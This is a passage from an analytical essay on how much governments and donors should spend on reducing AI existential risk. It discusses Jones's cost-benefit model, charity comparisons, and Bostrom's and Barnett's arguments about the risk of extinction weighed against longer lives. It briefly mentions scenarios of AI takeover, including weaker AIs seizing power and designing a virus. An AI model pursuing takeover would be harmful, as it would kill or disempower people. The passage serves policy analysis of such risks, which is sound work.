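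The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. Each period in the baseline model lasts ten years, and the model calculates the fall in risk from the total spending over those ten years. It then compares this spending with the value of a life, set at 180 years of consumption, but treats those years as 180 ten-year periods. (It first makes a smaller adjustment because people will have fewer years left when the danger comes.) This makes safety spending look ten times as cost-effective as it is.

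If we measure costs and benefits in the same units and keep the other baseline assumptions, the first dollar spent on safety gives people alive today about 42 cents of benefit, so the best budget is zero. Adding Jones's one future generation raises the best budget to about 5% of GDP a year. So if safety spending is as ineffective as the baseline assumes, the case for a huge budget depends on counting future people. Using the same units would also make zero the best budget in more of the simulations.

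The rough calculation still holds, but it gives a smaller figure. Its 1.8% is a share of one year's consumption, or about $1,000 per person over the whole decade. For 340 million Americans, that is $340 billion in total, or $34 billion a year.

Jones's more modest public statements are therefore easier to defend than the model's headline results. In slides from August 2025, he concludes that spending a third of 1% of GDP, about $100 billion, is straightforward to justify. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports a higher minimum of 1% of GDP, more than $310 billion a year. Jones says in the article that he can't give an exact figure, but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

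The table shows how much each budget would have to reduce the risk for its benefits to Americans alive today to justify its cost. One column uses Jones's value of $10 million per life and assumes no discounting and a catastrophe that kills everyone. The other uses Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions.

| Budget | Cost over ten years | Cut needed, Jones's value of life | Cut needed, Shulman and Thornley's assumptions |
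|---|---|---|---|
| AI work in Shulman and Thornley's package | $10 billion | 0.0003 points | 0.002 points |
| $100 billion a year | $1 trillion | 0.03 points | 0.2 points |
| 1% of GDP a year | $3.1 trillion | 0.09 points | 0.6 points |
| 8.1% of GDP a year | $25 trillion | 0.7 points | 4.9 points |
| 15.8% of GDP a year | $49 trillion | 1.4 points | 9.5 points |

If the risk is 1%, the spending in the last row would not be justified in either column, even if it eliminated the risk entirely. Eliminating 0.2% of the risk would be enough to justify the $10 billion programme in both columns. A budget of $100 billion a year would have to eliminate 3% of the risk on Jones's value of life and about 20% on the more cautious assumptions.

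### How much safety does a dollar buy?

These thresholds are useful only if we have some idea of what safety spending achieves, and published guesses differ enormously. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, which implies that a cut of 0.1 points costs $100 billion. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to achieve the same cut, though mostly through work on dangers other than AI. On Jones's baseline curve, it costs about a third of a year's GDP, or $10 trillion. At $10 million a life, the cut is worth $3.4 trillion to Americans alive today, so the benefits easily exceed the costs on the first two guesses but fall short on the third.

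None of these figures comes from measurement. Shulman and Thornley say they lack the space to defend theirs fully, so they offer a thought experiment. They imagine a huge set of worlds that match everything we know about our own, and claim that their package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this "a low bar". That seems reasonable for the package as a whole, because vaccines and better laboratories have fairly predictable effects. The claim is harder to judge for AI, because researchers don't agree on which methods would control a system much smarter than they are.

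The economist Danial Lashkari pressed this point in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, when Jones presented the model at a National Bureau of Economic Research meeting in July 2025. Lashkari called the paper "admirably bold" but questioned the 0.01 figure for effectiveness. His slides also show that Jones's two methods give very different results. The rough one gives about $1,000 per person, while the baseline model gives 16% of $86,000, or nearly $14,000. He noted that people in the pandemic knew what they were paying for and could see who was dying, whereas with AI both the danger and the investment are much less clear. He suggested climate change as another comparison, since its probabilities are more predictable, and put US spending on it at 0.6–1.2% of GDP.

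Lashkari also questioned whether safety spending is separate from AI development. Jones takes the development of AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safe, whereas in an earlier model, from 2024, he asked whether to develop it. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast AI develops. The economist Joshua Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, goes further and argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI progress dramatically. If he is right, the main cost of safety is the benefit people lose while they wait, which a research budget doesn't include.

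Jones doesn't seem to have published a direct reply. In slides from the following month, Jones does state more plainly the baseline assumption that spending a year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones ends the slides by asking which strategies would be effective, and whether governments should slow AI development or tax the chips it uses.

Lashkari's complaint about surveys is less damaging. He quoted critics who think that people worried about extinction designed the best-known survey of AI researchers and slanted its questions. But Jones's baseline risk is 1%, a fifth of that survey's median answer, and the $10 billion programme could pass a cost-benefit test at a risk well below 1%.

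A newer model measures safety effort in computing power, which AI companies must divide between serving customers, building stronger systems and making them safe. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a company that is 18 months from building AI that surpasses the top human experts. The company takes computing power equal to about two months of its customers' usual service and uses it for safety research, most heavily at the start. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. This removes between a third and just under a half of the risk, for a tiny fraction of what the same reduction would cost on Jones's curve. But Gan describes these results as a scenario built on judgments about risk, so they don't show which curve is closer to the truth.

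A government can learn something about how well safety spending works by starting to spend. Jones's model has a single spending decision for the whole period, but Lashkari pointed out that people learn about the danger as they go. An agency could spend $1 billion in the first year, see which projects produce useful results, and then decide whether the next $10 billion is worthwhile.

### From traffic deaths to extinction

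Even if we knew what a programme would achieve, the value of a statistical life might not apply to it. Economists derive that figure from individual risks of death of around 1 in 10,000. An AI catastrophe could be a hundred times as likely and kill everyone at once.

The size of the risk is a problem mainly for large budgets. People who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death won't necessarily pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance, because one person losing more than a year's income hurts far more than a hundred people losing $1,000 each. Jones allows for this by assuming that each further dollar of lost consumption hurts more than the one before. A $10 billion programme hardly raises the problem, because it costs each person $30 and has to change their chance of dying by about 1 in 90,000, a smaller change than those from which economists derive the figure.

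Some models also imply a very high willingness to pay to eliminate large risks. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, society would give up 70% or more of its consumption each year to eliminate a 10% risk of immediate extinction. But in that model, society secures a prosperous life that goes on indefinitely, which is worth much more than the 40 more years or so that an average person can expect today.

Extinction may also differ from a large number of separate deaths. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), a comment on Jones, the economist Judith Chevalier looks at what the United States has paid to protect itself from asteroids, which could also kill people everywhere. She generously puts the cost at $3 billion and guesses that the work has halved the danger. Over ten years, that lowers each American's risk by about 1.2 in 100,000 and saves roughly 4,000 lives in expectation. The government therefore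 paid about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's model uses for people who will have ten fewer years left to live when the danger comes.

If a life is valued at $0.75 million, Shulman and Thornley's package would be worth only $55 billion to Americans alive today and would clearly fail a cost-benefit test. To pass, the AI work would have to lower the risk by 1 in 5,500 instead of 1 in 52,000. That reduction is less than 2% of a 1.05% risk, so a modest AI programme could still pass.

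It isn't clear that the lower value is right. A government's spending can differ from what its citizens want, and Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which 60% of Americans thought asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it. People may find very small probabilities hard to judge. There are also reasons to use a higher value than usual. Shulman and Thornley note that the US Environmental Protection Agency and the British Treasury have both recommended valuing the prevention of cancer deaths above that of accidental deaths, because cancer is a worse way to die. Shulman and Thornley think the same applies to death by nuclear winter or an engineered plague. They would also let governments count what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations, but their main calculation doesn't depend on this.

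### Could governments spend the money well?

When Shulman and Thornley made their estimate, the world was spending less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, and they praised a $20 million grant programme as an example of government funding. Much of the best work was probably still unfunded. Funding has since grown. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up institutes and programmes. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Longview, which advises large donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its total for 2024. A new $10 billion would have to go to projects that these funders haven't already paid for.

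Larger sums would be harder to spend. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts all US government contracts and grants related to AI at about $20.4 billion for 2013 to 2024, an average of $1.7 billion a year. A safety programme of $1 billion a year would be more than half that average. Jones's $100 billion a year would be nearly 60 times the average, and agencies would have to find researchers, computers and competent reviewers on the same scale.

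Spending more money than there are good ideas to fund could also do harm. One commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's paper, feared that a sudden $100 billion a year would leave the world worse off than no spending. People who work on AI risk already accuse one another of making it worse, and some safety research also makes AI systems more capable. Cost-benefit analysis can allow for this by lowering the expected effect of each dollar, and if that effect is negative, the spending isn't justified however highly we value a life. The danger seems much smaller for $1 billion a year, which reviewers could direct to the best proposals and stop if the results were bad.

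Countries also have a reason to let others pay. If American research makes AI safer, people in France and Brazil benefit whether or not their countries contributed. Chevalier finds this pattern in asteroid defence, where the United States and Europe do nearly all the spending. The minister and economist Andrew Leigh adds in his Giblin Lecture, published by the Australian Treasury as *The economics of human extinction* (2026), that prevention rarely wins votes, because a government that succeeds can point only to a disaster that didn't happen.

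Free-riding weakens a country's incentive to pay for a programme, but the programme is still worth funding if its benefits to that country exceed its cost. Shulman and Thornley's calculation counts only benefits to Americans, and the $10 billion of AI work would need only a tiny effect to be worth its cost to them. Free-riding matters more for expensive measures. If cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points cost $1 trillion, the United States would be paying more than the $646 billion that the cut is worth to it on Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, but if a group of countries shared the cost, each could gain more than it paid.

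## Is AI risk still a top cause for donors who count only people alive today?

A government can justify a $10 billion AI safety programme if its citizens gain more than it costs them. A donor who wants to save as many people as possible has a harder test to meet, because the programme must save more lives than the same money would elsewhere.

### Two prices for a life

US agencies value preventing one expected death at roughly $7 million to $12 million. The best charities save lives for less than a thousandth of that. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) estimates an average cost per life saved of $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for payments that encourage parents in northern Nigeria to vaccinate their babies, and $5,500 for mosquito nets.

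Donors can save a life for less than the official American value of one. A mosquito net costs about $6, and many children who need one have parents and governments that can't afford enough of them. A programme can therefore be well worth its cost to Americans and still save far fewer lives than the same money spent on nets.

Donors also count more people than governments do, which narrows the gap between their spending limits. The 2022 comparison valued an American life at $5 million and assumed that charities save a life for $3,000, which is a difference of a factor of about 1,700. But the world has about 24 times as many people as the United States, so the limits for reducing existential risk by one percentage point, $16.5 trillion for the US government and $234 billion for donors, differ only by a factor of 70.

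When only Americans alive today counted, the government's break-even threshold for the $10 billion AI programme was a risk reduction of 0.0019 percentage points. At $4,500 per life, charities could save 2.2 million people with the same money. If a catastrophe would kill five-ninths of humanity, as Shulman and Thornley assume, the programme would have to lower its probability by 0.05 percentage points to save as many people on average, which is 26 times the government's threshold. On Ord's estimate of the risk, that means eliminating about 5% of it instead of 0.2%.

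### Lifland's challenge

The comparison with GiveWell appeared in a reply to Eli Lifland, whose 2022 forum post questioned whether existential risk would still be a priority if future people didn't count. Lifland was suspicious of the claim that people with such different moral views would reach the same practical conclusion. He roughly estimated the cost of saving one person alive today at $375 through AI safety, $1,000 through work on pandemics, $1,250 through preventing nuclear war and $4,500 through GiveWell's charities.

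The AI figure started from an older guess by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that another $100 million a year would lower AI risk by 1%. Lifland assumed that the spending would last 30 years and that the 1% meant a hundredth of the existing risk. If the risk is 10%, spending $3 billion would lower it to 9.9%, saving an expected eight million of the eight billion people alive.

On these numbers, AI safety saves lives at one-twelfth the cost of global health charities. Lifland still concluded that giving it strong priority may require caring about future people, because the estimates were too fragile to support a strong preference between causes. For example, a published estimate for pandemic work implied about $104,000 per life, but Lifland lowered it to $1,000 because its authors described it as conservative and because the work would also prevent smaller pandemics. Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker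 at what is now Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, thought 80,000 Hours had been too optimistic about what AI work could achieve. He thought AI safety might have to count benefits to future people to be more cost-effective than mosquito nets, but not to pass a government's test.

Lifland also gave a range of $125 to $1,250 per life for existential risk work in general, but on a weaker basis. The range came from a proposal for a fund that would pay $100 million to $1 billion for each cut of 0.01 percentage points in existential risk. One reader objected that this was a proposed funding bar and not a measured cost, just as announcing that GiveWell should fund anything that saves a life for $500 wouldn't show that any such programme exists. The fund's proposer replied that the work might still be that cheap, but agreed that the range needed a moderate penalty. Some of the projects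 in mind, such as a refuge for a few thousand people, would help civilisation recover after a catastrophe but do little for the billions who die in it.

Another reader noticed that people alive today will gradually be replaced by others over the century to which Ord's 10% applies. Lifland had counted eight billion lives for every catastrophe prevented, whatever its date. We can estimate the effect of correcting this by treating everyone like the earlier 40-year-old who would live to 80. If each death takes 40 years of life, Lifland's $375 per life is about $9 per year. If the danger is spread evenly over the century, a catastrophe takes only eight years from such a person on average, and the cost rises to $47 per year. A young child whom a charity saves for $4,500 may live another 60 years, at $75 per year. AI safety is still cheaper per year of life, but by a factor of 1.6, compared with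 12 when counting lives.

Lifland's list also put the cost of animal welfare work at $450 for the equivalent of one human life. That figure is irrelevant to a donor who counts only people. The work may not appeal to a donor who also counts animals alive today, since farmed chickens live from 40 days to two years and most reforms benefit birds that haven't hatched yet.

### Lewis's earlier estimate

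Four years earlier, Gregory Lewis's *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018) made what Lewis believed was the first such calculation. If all 7.6 billion people then alive had died at once, they would have lost an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction, spread evenly over the century, and that spending $1 billion in a given year would remove a hundredth of that year's risk. The model allowed for uncertainty in these inputs and gave a cost of $1,500 to $26,000 per year of life saved, with a mean of $9,200.

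The mean cost per year of life may make the spending look worse than it is. Lewis also reports that the $1 billion would save an expected 330,000 or so years of life, or about $3,000 per year. The two figures probably differ because an average of costs is heavily affected by cases where the work achieves almost nothing. A donor who wants to save as many years of life as possible should use the lower figure.

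Either way, Lewis thought reducing existential risk was a good buy compared with extra health spending in rich countries, but unlikely to be the best buy. Like Lifland, Lewis was suspicious of a calculation that happened to make one cause best on every moral view. Lewis also noted that the inputs were cautious by the standards of people working on these risks. One reader suggested that someone very worried about AI could reasonably assume a 10% chance that it kills everyone within 50 years, and that spending $1 billion once would remove a hundredth of that risk. Those assumptions give a cost of $125 per life saved. The reader was probably not quite so optimistic, but still preferred work on AI risk to poverty reduction as a way of helping people alive today.

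Lewis's calculation and this one both count only people alive today, but their estimates of the cost of a given reduction in risk differ by a factor of 1,000. A factor of 10 comes from assuming different levels of risk, and a further factor of 100 comes from whether $1 billion is spent once or every year for a century.

### Later money buys less

The first grants in a neglected field go to its best projects, so later grants tend to do less good. The commenter who calculated the $234 billion threshold thought that removing the first percentage point of existential risk might cost $10 billion, which would save lives about 20 times as cheaply as GiveWell's charities. The next point might cost $100 billion or more, which would eliminate most of that advantage. Since the world was likely to spend tens of billions on these risks over the following decades, the commenter expected an additional donation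 to do 10 to 100 times less good per dollar than the first billion. On these estimates, a donor who counted only people alive today could reasonably prefer malaria charities.

When that comment appeared, the world was spending less than $300 million a year on the main ways of reducing all existential risks. AI safety alone now receives several times as much. The major funders listed in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, though these totals include some double counting. Over half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its AI safety commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and should pass $1 billion in 2026.

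Global health charities face diminishing returns too. GiveWell scores grants as multiples of a fixed benchmark. In 2025 it generally required a score of at least 8 and averaged 16, so the weakest grants did about half as much good per dollar as the average one. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) explains that GiveWell has since lowered the minimum to 6 because it expects more money. Coefficient Giving, which provided the $1 billion, has halved its standard for global health. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that it will now fund programmes that save a year of healthy life for $100. For a donor choosing between the two causes today, the global health figure to compare with AI safety is therefore about $100 per year of healthy life, or $6,000 for a child with 60 years ahead.

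### The comparison in 2026

Shorter timelines strengthen the case for AI safety, because nearly everyone now living would still be alive to benefit. In the earlier example, there is a 2% chance that AI takes over within ten years and kills half of humanity. If the four billion victims would each lose 30 years, a takeover would destroy 120 billion years of life. To match global health at $100 per year of life saved, an extra $1 billion would have to save an expected ten million years. That means lowering the chance of a takeover by about 0.008 percentage points, or 1/240 of the 2% risk. If the risk is 0.2%, the same money would have to remove 1/24 of it.

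This alone greatly lowers the cost in Lewis's estimate. Suppose $1 billion still removes a hundredth of one year's risk, but the risk is 0.2% a year for the next decade. The cost falls to about $400 per year of life, which is still four times the cost per year of life in global health.

The table keeps the size and date of the catastrophe fixed and varies only what the money achieves. Some of the guesses are about existential risk in general, not just AI risk, and all of them were made before funding recently grew.

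| Guess about what the money achieves | Cost of a 0.1-point cut in risk | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic case from a reader replying to Lewis | $1 billion | $8 |
| Lifland, from 80,000 Hours | $3 billion | $25 |
| Reader replying to Lifland, for the second percentage point | $10 billion | $83 |
| Greaves and MacAskill | $100 billion | $830 |
| Lewis, original inputs | $1 trillion | $8,300 |
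| Jones, baseline curve | $10 trillion | $83,000 |

AI safety is clearly better than global health under the first two guesses, about equal under the third, and much worse under the last three. The highest cost is 10,000 times the lowest. Experts also disagree about speculative grants in global health, but by much less. When Coefficient Giving and GiveWell each assessed a sample of Coefficient's riskier global health grants in 2025, their estimates differed by a factor of about three, according to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025).

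Better research is unlikely to narrow the range of estimates for AI soon. Researchers can't run randomised trials of existential catastrophes, and *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* says natural experiments are unlikely too. A commenter in the forum discussion *Is there an AI safety GiveWell* says AI changes so quickly that each estimate is less useful than it would be in global health. GiveWell relies on studies that can take eight years to complete, while a line of AI safety research can go out of fashion within a few years.

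Some guesses can still be ruled out. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates that a typical AI safety researcher averts 31 microdooms, each a one-in-a-million cut in existential risk. If the field's roughly 1,100 researchers each did that, they would lower the risk by 3.4 percentage points, more than the entire 2% in the example. The estimate can therefore be right only if the risk is considerably higher than 2%.

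### What an extra dollar does now

A simple way to model diminishing returns is to assume that each doubling of all past effort removes the same share of the remaining risk. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), a forum post by a university student, uses 5% per doubling, a figure from a forum comment. If the field has spent $4 billion so far, another $1 billion is about a third of a doubling and removes 1.6% of the risk, four times the reduction needed to match global health in the example. Once the field has spent about $17 billion, the next $1 billion only just matches global health. If each doubling removes only 1% of the risk, that point comes at about $3 billion, which the field may already have passed.

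TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock market listings. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, AI safety funding would pass $17 billion within about four years. Global health would probably receive some of the new money too, which would raise the cost of saving a life there.

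The student also argues that short timelines make a global health donation less valuable. If AI kills everyone, a child saved this year may live only a few more years, and if AI goes well, it may cure malaria anyway. The first point is sound, but it lowers the donation's value only slightly when the risk is 2%. The second applies only to donations that take effect after the cure arrives, because a medicine invented in 2033 comes too late for a child who would die of malaria in 2027 without the donation.

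For now, AI safety may lack people more than money. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that when the organization hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. A donor who only adds to that account achieves little at first. But a donor who finds a good project that the large funders have missed may do much better than the averages suggest, and so may someone who goes to work in the field.

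AI safety is therefore a serious candidate for donors who count only people alive today, but they have no secure reason to rank it first. Giving future people even moderate weight could tip the choice toward AI safety. On Greaves and MacAskill's guess, AI safety costs about eight times as much per year of life as global health. A donor who thinks losing all future generations would be ten times as bad as losing the present one would still prefer AI safety, provided that the catastrophe would prevent those generations from existing.

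## Would people alive today gain more from superintelligence than they risk?

The estimates above include the people AI might kill but not those it might save. About 60 million people die each year, mostly from ageing or disease, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted could perhaps find cures. Someone who counts only people alive today has to weigh these deaths too. MacAskill warned in 2022 that such a person might want AI to come sooner, and others have since quantified this tradeoff.

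### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom's 2003 paper helped found the longtermist case for caution. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he sets aside future generations and asks what would be best for people who already exist. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because age and illness will kill nearly everyone now living within several decades.

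Bostrom thinks it is misleading to compare AI development to Russian roulette, as its critics often do, because a person who refuses to play is safe. He compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without the operation, the patient may live for several more months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. The operation could kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, it brings many more years in better health. The decision depends on how dangerous the operation is, how much the patient would enjoy the extra years, and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon become available.

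The analogy makes developing superintelligence look better than it should in one respect. The patient has only months to live, while the average person alive today has about 40 years left and so has much more to lose if superintelligence goes wrong.

### The go/no-go model

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person lives another 40 years, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, new medicine lowers everyone's yearly chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

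The launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. It raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

Launching superintelligence therefore raises life expectancy as long as the chance of survival, 1 − *x*, is more than 40/1,400, or about 3%, which means the risk of extinction has to be below about 97%.

Bostrom also considers a case where success adds only 20 years of life. The condition is then (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the threshold falls to 33%. If life after the launch is also twice as good as it is now, the threshold rises to 67%.

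The 97% is the risk at which the two options give the same life expectancy, and Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting every risk below it. When a reader took the model to show that such a risk was acceptable, Bostrom replied that this description could be highly misleading. The model ignores who gains and who loses, and it assumes that people value a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. The rest of the paper is mostly about when to launch, and the paper concludes that its analysis "does not on its own imply" support for any particular policy.

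The 97% also refers to the chance of extinction. Bostrom thinks the tolerable chance of launching a misaligned superintelligence could be higher, perhaps even 100% on the model's assumptions, because such an AI might spare many people. This holds only if the survivors also get the long lives, which an AI that had just taken over the world might not give them.

If superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing extinction, success would have to add 4.4 years to the average person's life to make building it better than never building it. If the chance is 1%, success would have to add about five months. So for people who think the danger is small, and who care only about the life expectancy of people now living, ordinary medical progress would be enough to justify building it, even without lives of 1,400 years.

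### More money and more years

Lashkari contrasted Jones's model of safety spending with his earlier work on whether society should develop dangerous AI at all. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in a journal in 2024) starts with an AI that makes everyone's consumption grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year it is used. Jones deliberately chose a high growth rate that some observers think AI could achieve, and says that the 1% is made up. His aim is to find out what the decision depends on.

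The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, whether it takes a person from $10,000 to $20,000 a year or from $1 million to $2 million. If γ is 2 or 3, each doubling adds less than the one before.

If one more year of AI raises consumption by 10% and brings a 1% chance of losing everything, it is worthwhile as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times their yearly consumption. Jones puts the American ratio at about six, since a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. As people get richer, they value their lives more relative to further consumption, and once the ratio reaches ten, they should switch the AI off.

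With logarithmic utility, people should stop using AI after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the total chance of extinction has reached 33%. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If γ is 3, they should stop when the total risk reaches 2%. (Jones's 2025 slides give "2% or less" for both values of γ, which is a little too low when γ is 2.) If each year of AI brings a 2% chance of extinction instead of 1%, nobody should switch it on, even with logarithmic utility.

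Jones then considers a single decision to adopt AI or reject it, with all the extinction risk at the start. AI permanently raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, and it may also cut the yearly chance of dying from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. In the most extreme case, AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking.

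| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, living longer changes the answer far more than infinite wealth does, because there is a limit to how good consumption can make a year of life. If γ is 2, a year of an average American's life is already six-sevenths as good as consumption could make it. Infinite wealth could therefore improve each year by only a sixth, and ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that anyway. An extra year of life lets people enjoy everything they already have for a year longer.

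Longer life also offsets the risk directly. Jones describes mortality and extinction as being "in the same units" because a person can die of cancer or from AI, and only the total chance of dying matters. Superintelligence that raises the risk of extinction but lowers the risk of dying from other causes can leave people better off even if they don't care about getting richer.

Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), a summary and extension of Jones's paper, gives a simple explanation for thresholds of around 25%. Suppose people care 1% less about each year of life than about the year before. A life expectancy of 100 years is then worth 50 years in present terms, and one of 200 years is worth 67. A 25% chance of dying immediately reduces the 67 to 50.

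Jones's calculation includes people who are not yet born, but the argument doesn't depend on them. With these numbers, the result is the same for people alive today who discount their own future at 1% a year. The model also understates how much most people alive today would gain from longer lives, because it assumes they have 100 years left, and few do. For people with 40 years left, halving mortality would justify a risk of about 36% on Houlden's reasoning.

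Most people alive today are also poorer than the Americans in the model, and Jones notes that poor people have more reason to gamble for higher living standards. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should accept a 10% risk in exchange for faster growth alone, compared with 4.9% for the average American. A policy too dangerous for Americans could therefore be a reasonable gamble for many people in poorer countries, if they received the benefits.

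Houlden finds that Jones's first model makes AI look too attractive because it assumes the economy stops growing whenever AI is off. With almost logarithmic utility, adding ordinary growth of 2% a year shortens the best period of AI use from 37 years to 15, and so lowers the total risk worth taking from about 31% to 14%.

### Barnett's case for speed

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, thinks these benefits justify building AI faster. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he argues that longtermists are wrong to treat AI like an asteroid. An asteroid could end all intelligent life on Earth, but AI systems that killed humanity would still exist and could settle the galaxy, which Barnett calls a catastrophe of replacement. It would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but in his view it would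 not destroy the astronomical value that longtermists want to protect. If he is right, the lives that AI might end should be weighed against the lives it might save.

In another essay, Barnett says, as a rough guide, that people who think AI is more than 50% likely to kill everyone have good reason to want a delay, while those who put the risk below about 15% would do better to favour speed. He doesn't derive the 15% from a model. On life expectancy alone, a 15% risk is worth taking if success adds at least seven years to the average life. Hinton's estimate of 10–20% extends both above and below 15%. Barnett himself thinks the risk is very low and that delay would do little to reduce it.

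Some people who fear AI much more than Barnett does accept part of this argument. In one online debate, a participant who thought superintelligence was much more likely than not to kill everyone said that the case for slowing down would look "a lot worse" if future people didn't matter, but still thought rushing would be foolish.

### Doubts about the extra years

Nobody knows whether superintelligence would let people live for centuries. Bostrom assumes it would because he expects it to speed up medical research enormously. Barnett argues that most stories in which AI kills everyone require it to have extraordinary technology, such as the molecular machines Yudkowsky describes, and that such powerful technology could also cure ageing.

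The symmetry is incomplete because killing people is easier than keeping them young. An AI could design a deadly virus without understanding why people age. Greenblatt and Christiano both expect takeovers by weaker AIs to be deadlier, and an AI barely able to seize power might be unable to cure Alzheimer's disease. So Barnett's argument is stronger for the most capable systems.

The benefits might also go to only a few people. One reader of Bostrom's paper objected that its calculations always assume that everyone gets a longer life. Another feared that powerful people would make AI obey them and keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. The go/no-go model leaves out both possibilities.

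We can account for some of this doubt by assuming that a launch that doesn't kill everyone has only a 10% chance of giving people lives of 1,400 years, and otherwise changes nothing. Life expectancy after such a launch is then 176 years, and the threshold is still 77%. Even with a 1% chance, the threshold is 25%.

These thresholds stay high because a small chance of an enormous benefit dominates the calculation. The longtermist argument has the same structure, but the benefit is 100 trillion expected lives instead of 1,400 years. Readers who distrust this reasoning about future generations have reason to be wary of it here too.

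Small changes in how people value distant years also make a large difference. In many of his later models, Bostrom discounts future life at 3% a year, so a year of life 23 years from now counts about half as much as a year of life now. The table applies that rate to the go/no-go choice and keeps his assumption that the yearly chance of dying is constant.

| If the launch doesn't kill everyone | Threshold without discounting | Threshold at 3% a year |
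|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy of 1,400 years | 97% | 44% |
| Life expectancy of 60 years | 33% | 15% |
| 10% chance of 1,400 years, otherwise 40 | 77% | 7% |
| 1% chance of 1,400 years, otherwise 40 | 25% | 0.8% |

Someone who doubts the medical benefits and cares less about the distant future could therefore reject a risk of 10%, or even 1%, without giving any weight to future people.

People may also dislike gambling with the years they already have. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, even though the toss leaves their life expectancy unchanged. Bostrom allows for this with a figure from health economics, but the correction is small. In the go/no-go choice without discounting, it lowers the 97% to about 93% and the 33% to 26%.

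A more radical view is that 70 years or so make a full life and that further years add little. Bostrom suspects that people find this plausible because they associate old age with pain, loneliness and decline, which the new medicine is supposed to prevent. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would trade at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The patients valued the time they had left, but their answers are weak evidence about whether they would want another thousand years.

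### Medicine without superintelligence

If weaker AI or ordinary research could lengthen lives, people would have less to gain from superintelligence. Suppose medicine would add 20 years without it. In Bostrom's cautious case, where superintelligence also adds 20 years, the threshold for acceptable risk would fall from 33% to zero. In the optimistic case, it would fall only from 97% to 96%, because 60 remaining years is very little compared with 1,400.

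One critic complained that Bostrom admits a breakthrough against ageing could justify a much later launch but never estimates how likely one is. Bostrom does model a sharp fall in mortality before launch, but he doubts it would come quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world. In reply to readers, he agreed that better longevity medicine would be a good way to reduce the harm of waiting. He thought AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, though he noted that progress had been slow so far.

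Barnett is more doubtful that society could speed up systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down general-purpose AI. He argues that medical research depends on much of the rest of the economy. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have made MRI scanners widespread, because they also needed new industries, such as large plants for liquefying helium. Barnett expects general-purpose AI agents to do far more for health because they could do many kinds of work, but he thinks the abilities that make them useful also make them dangerous.

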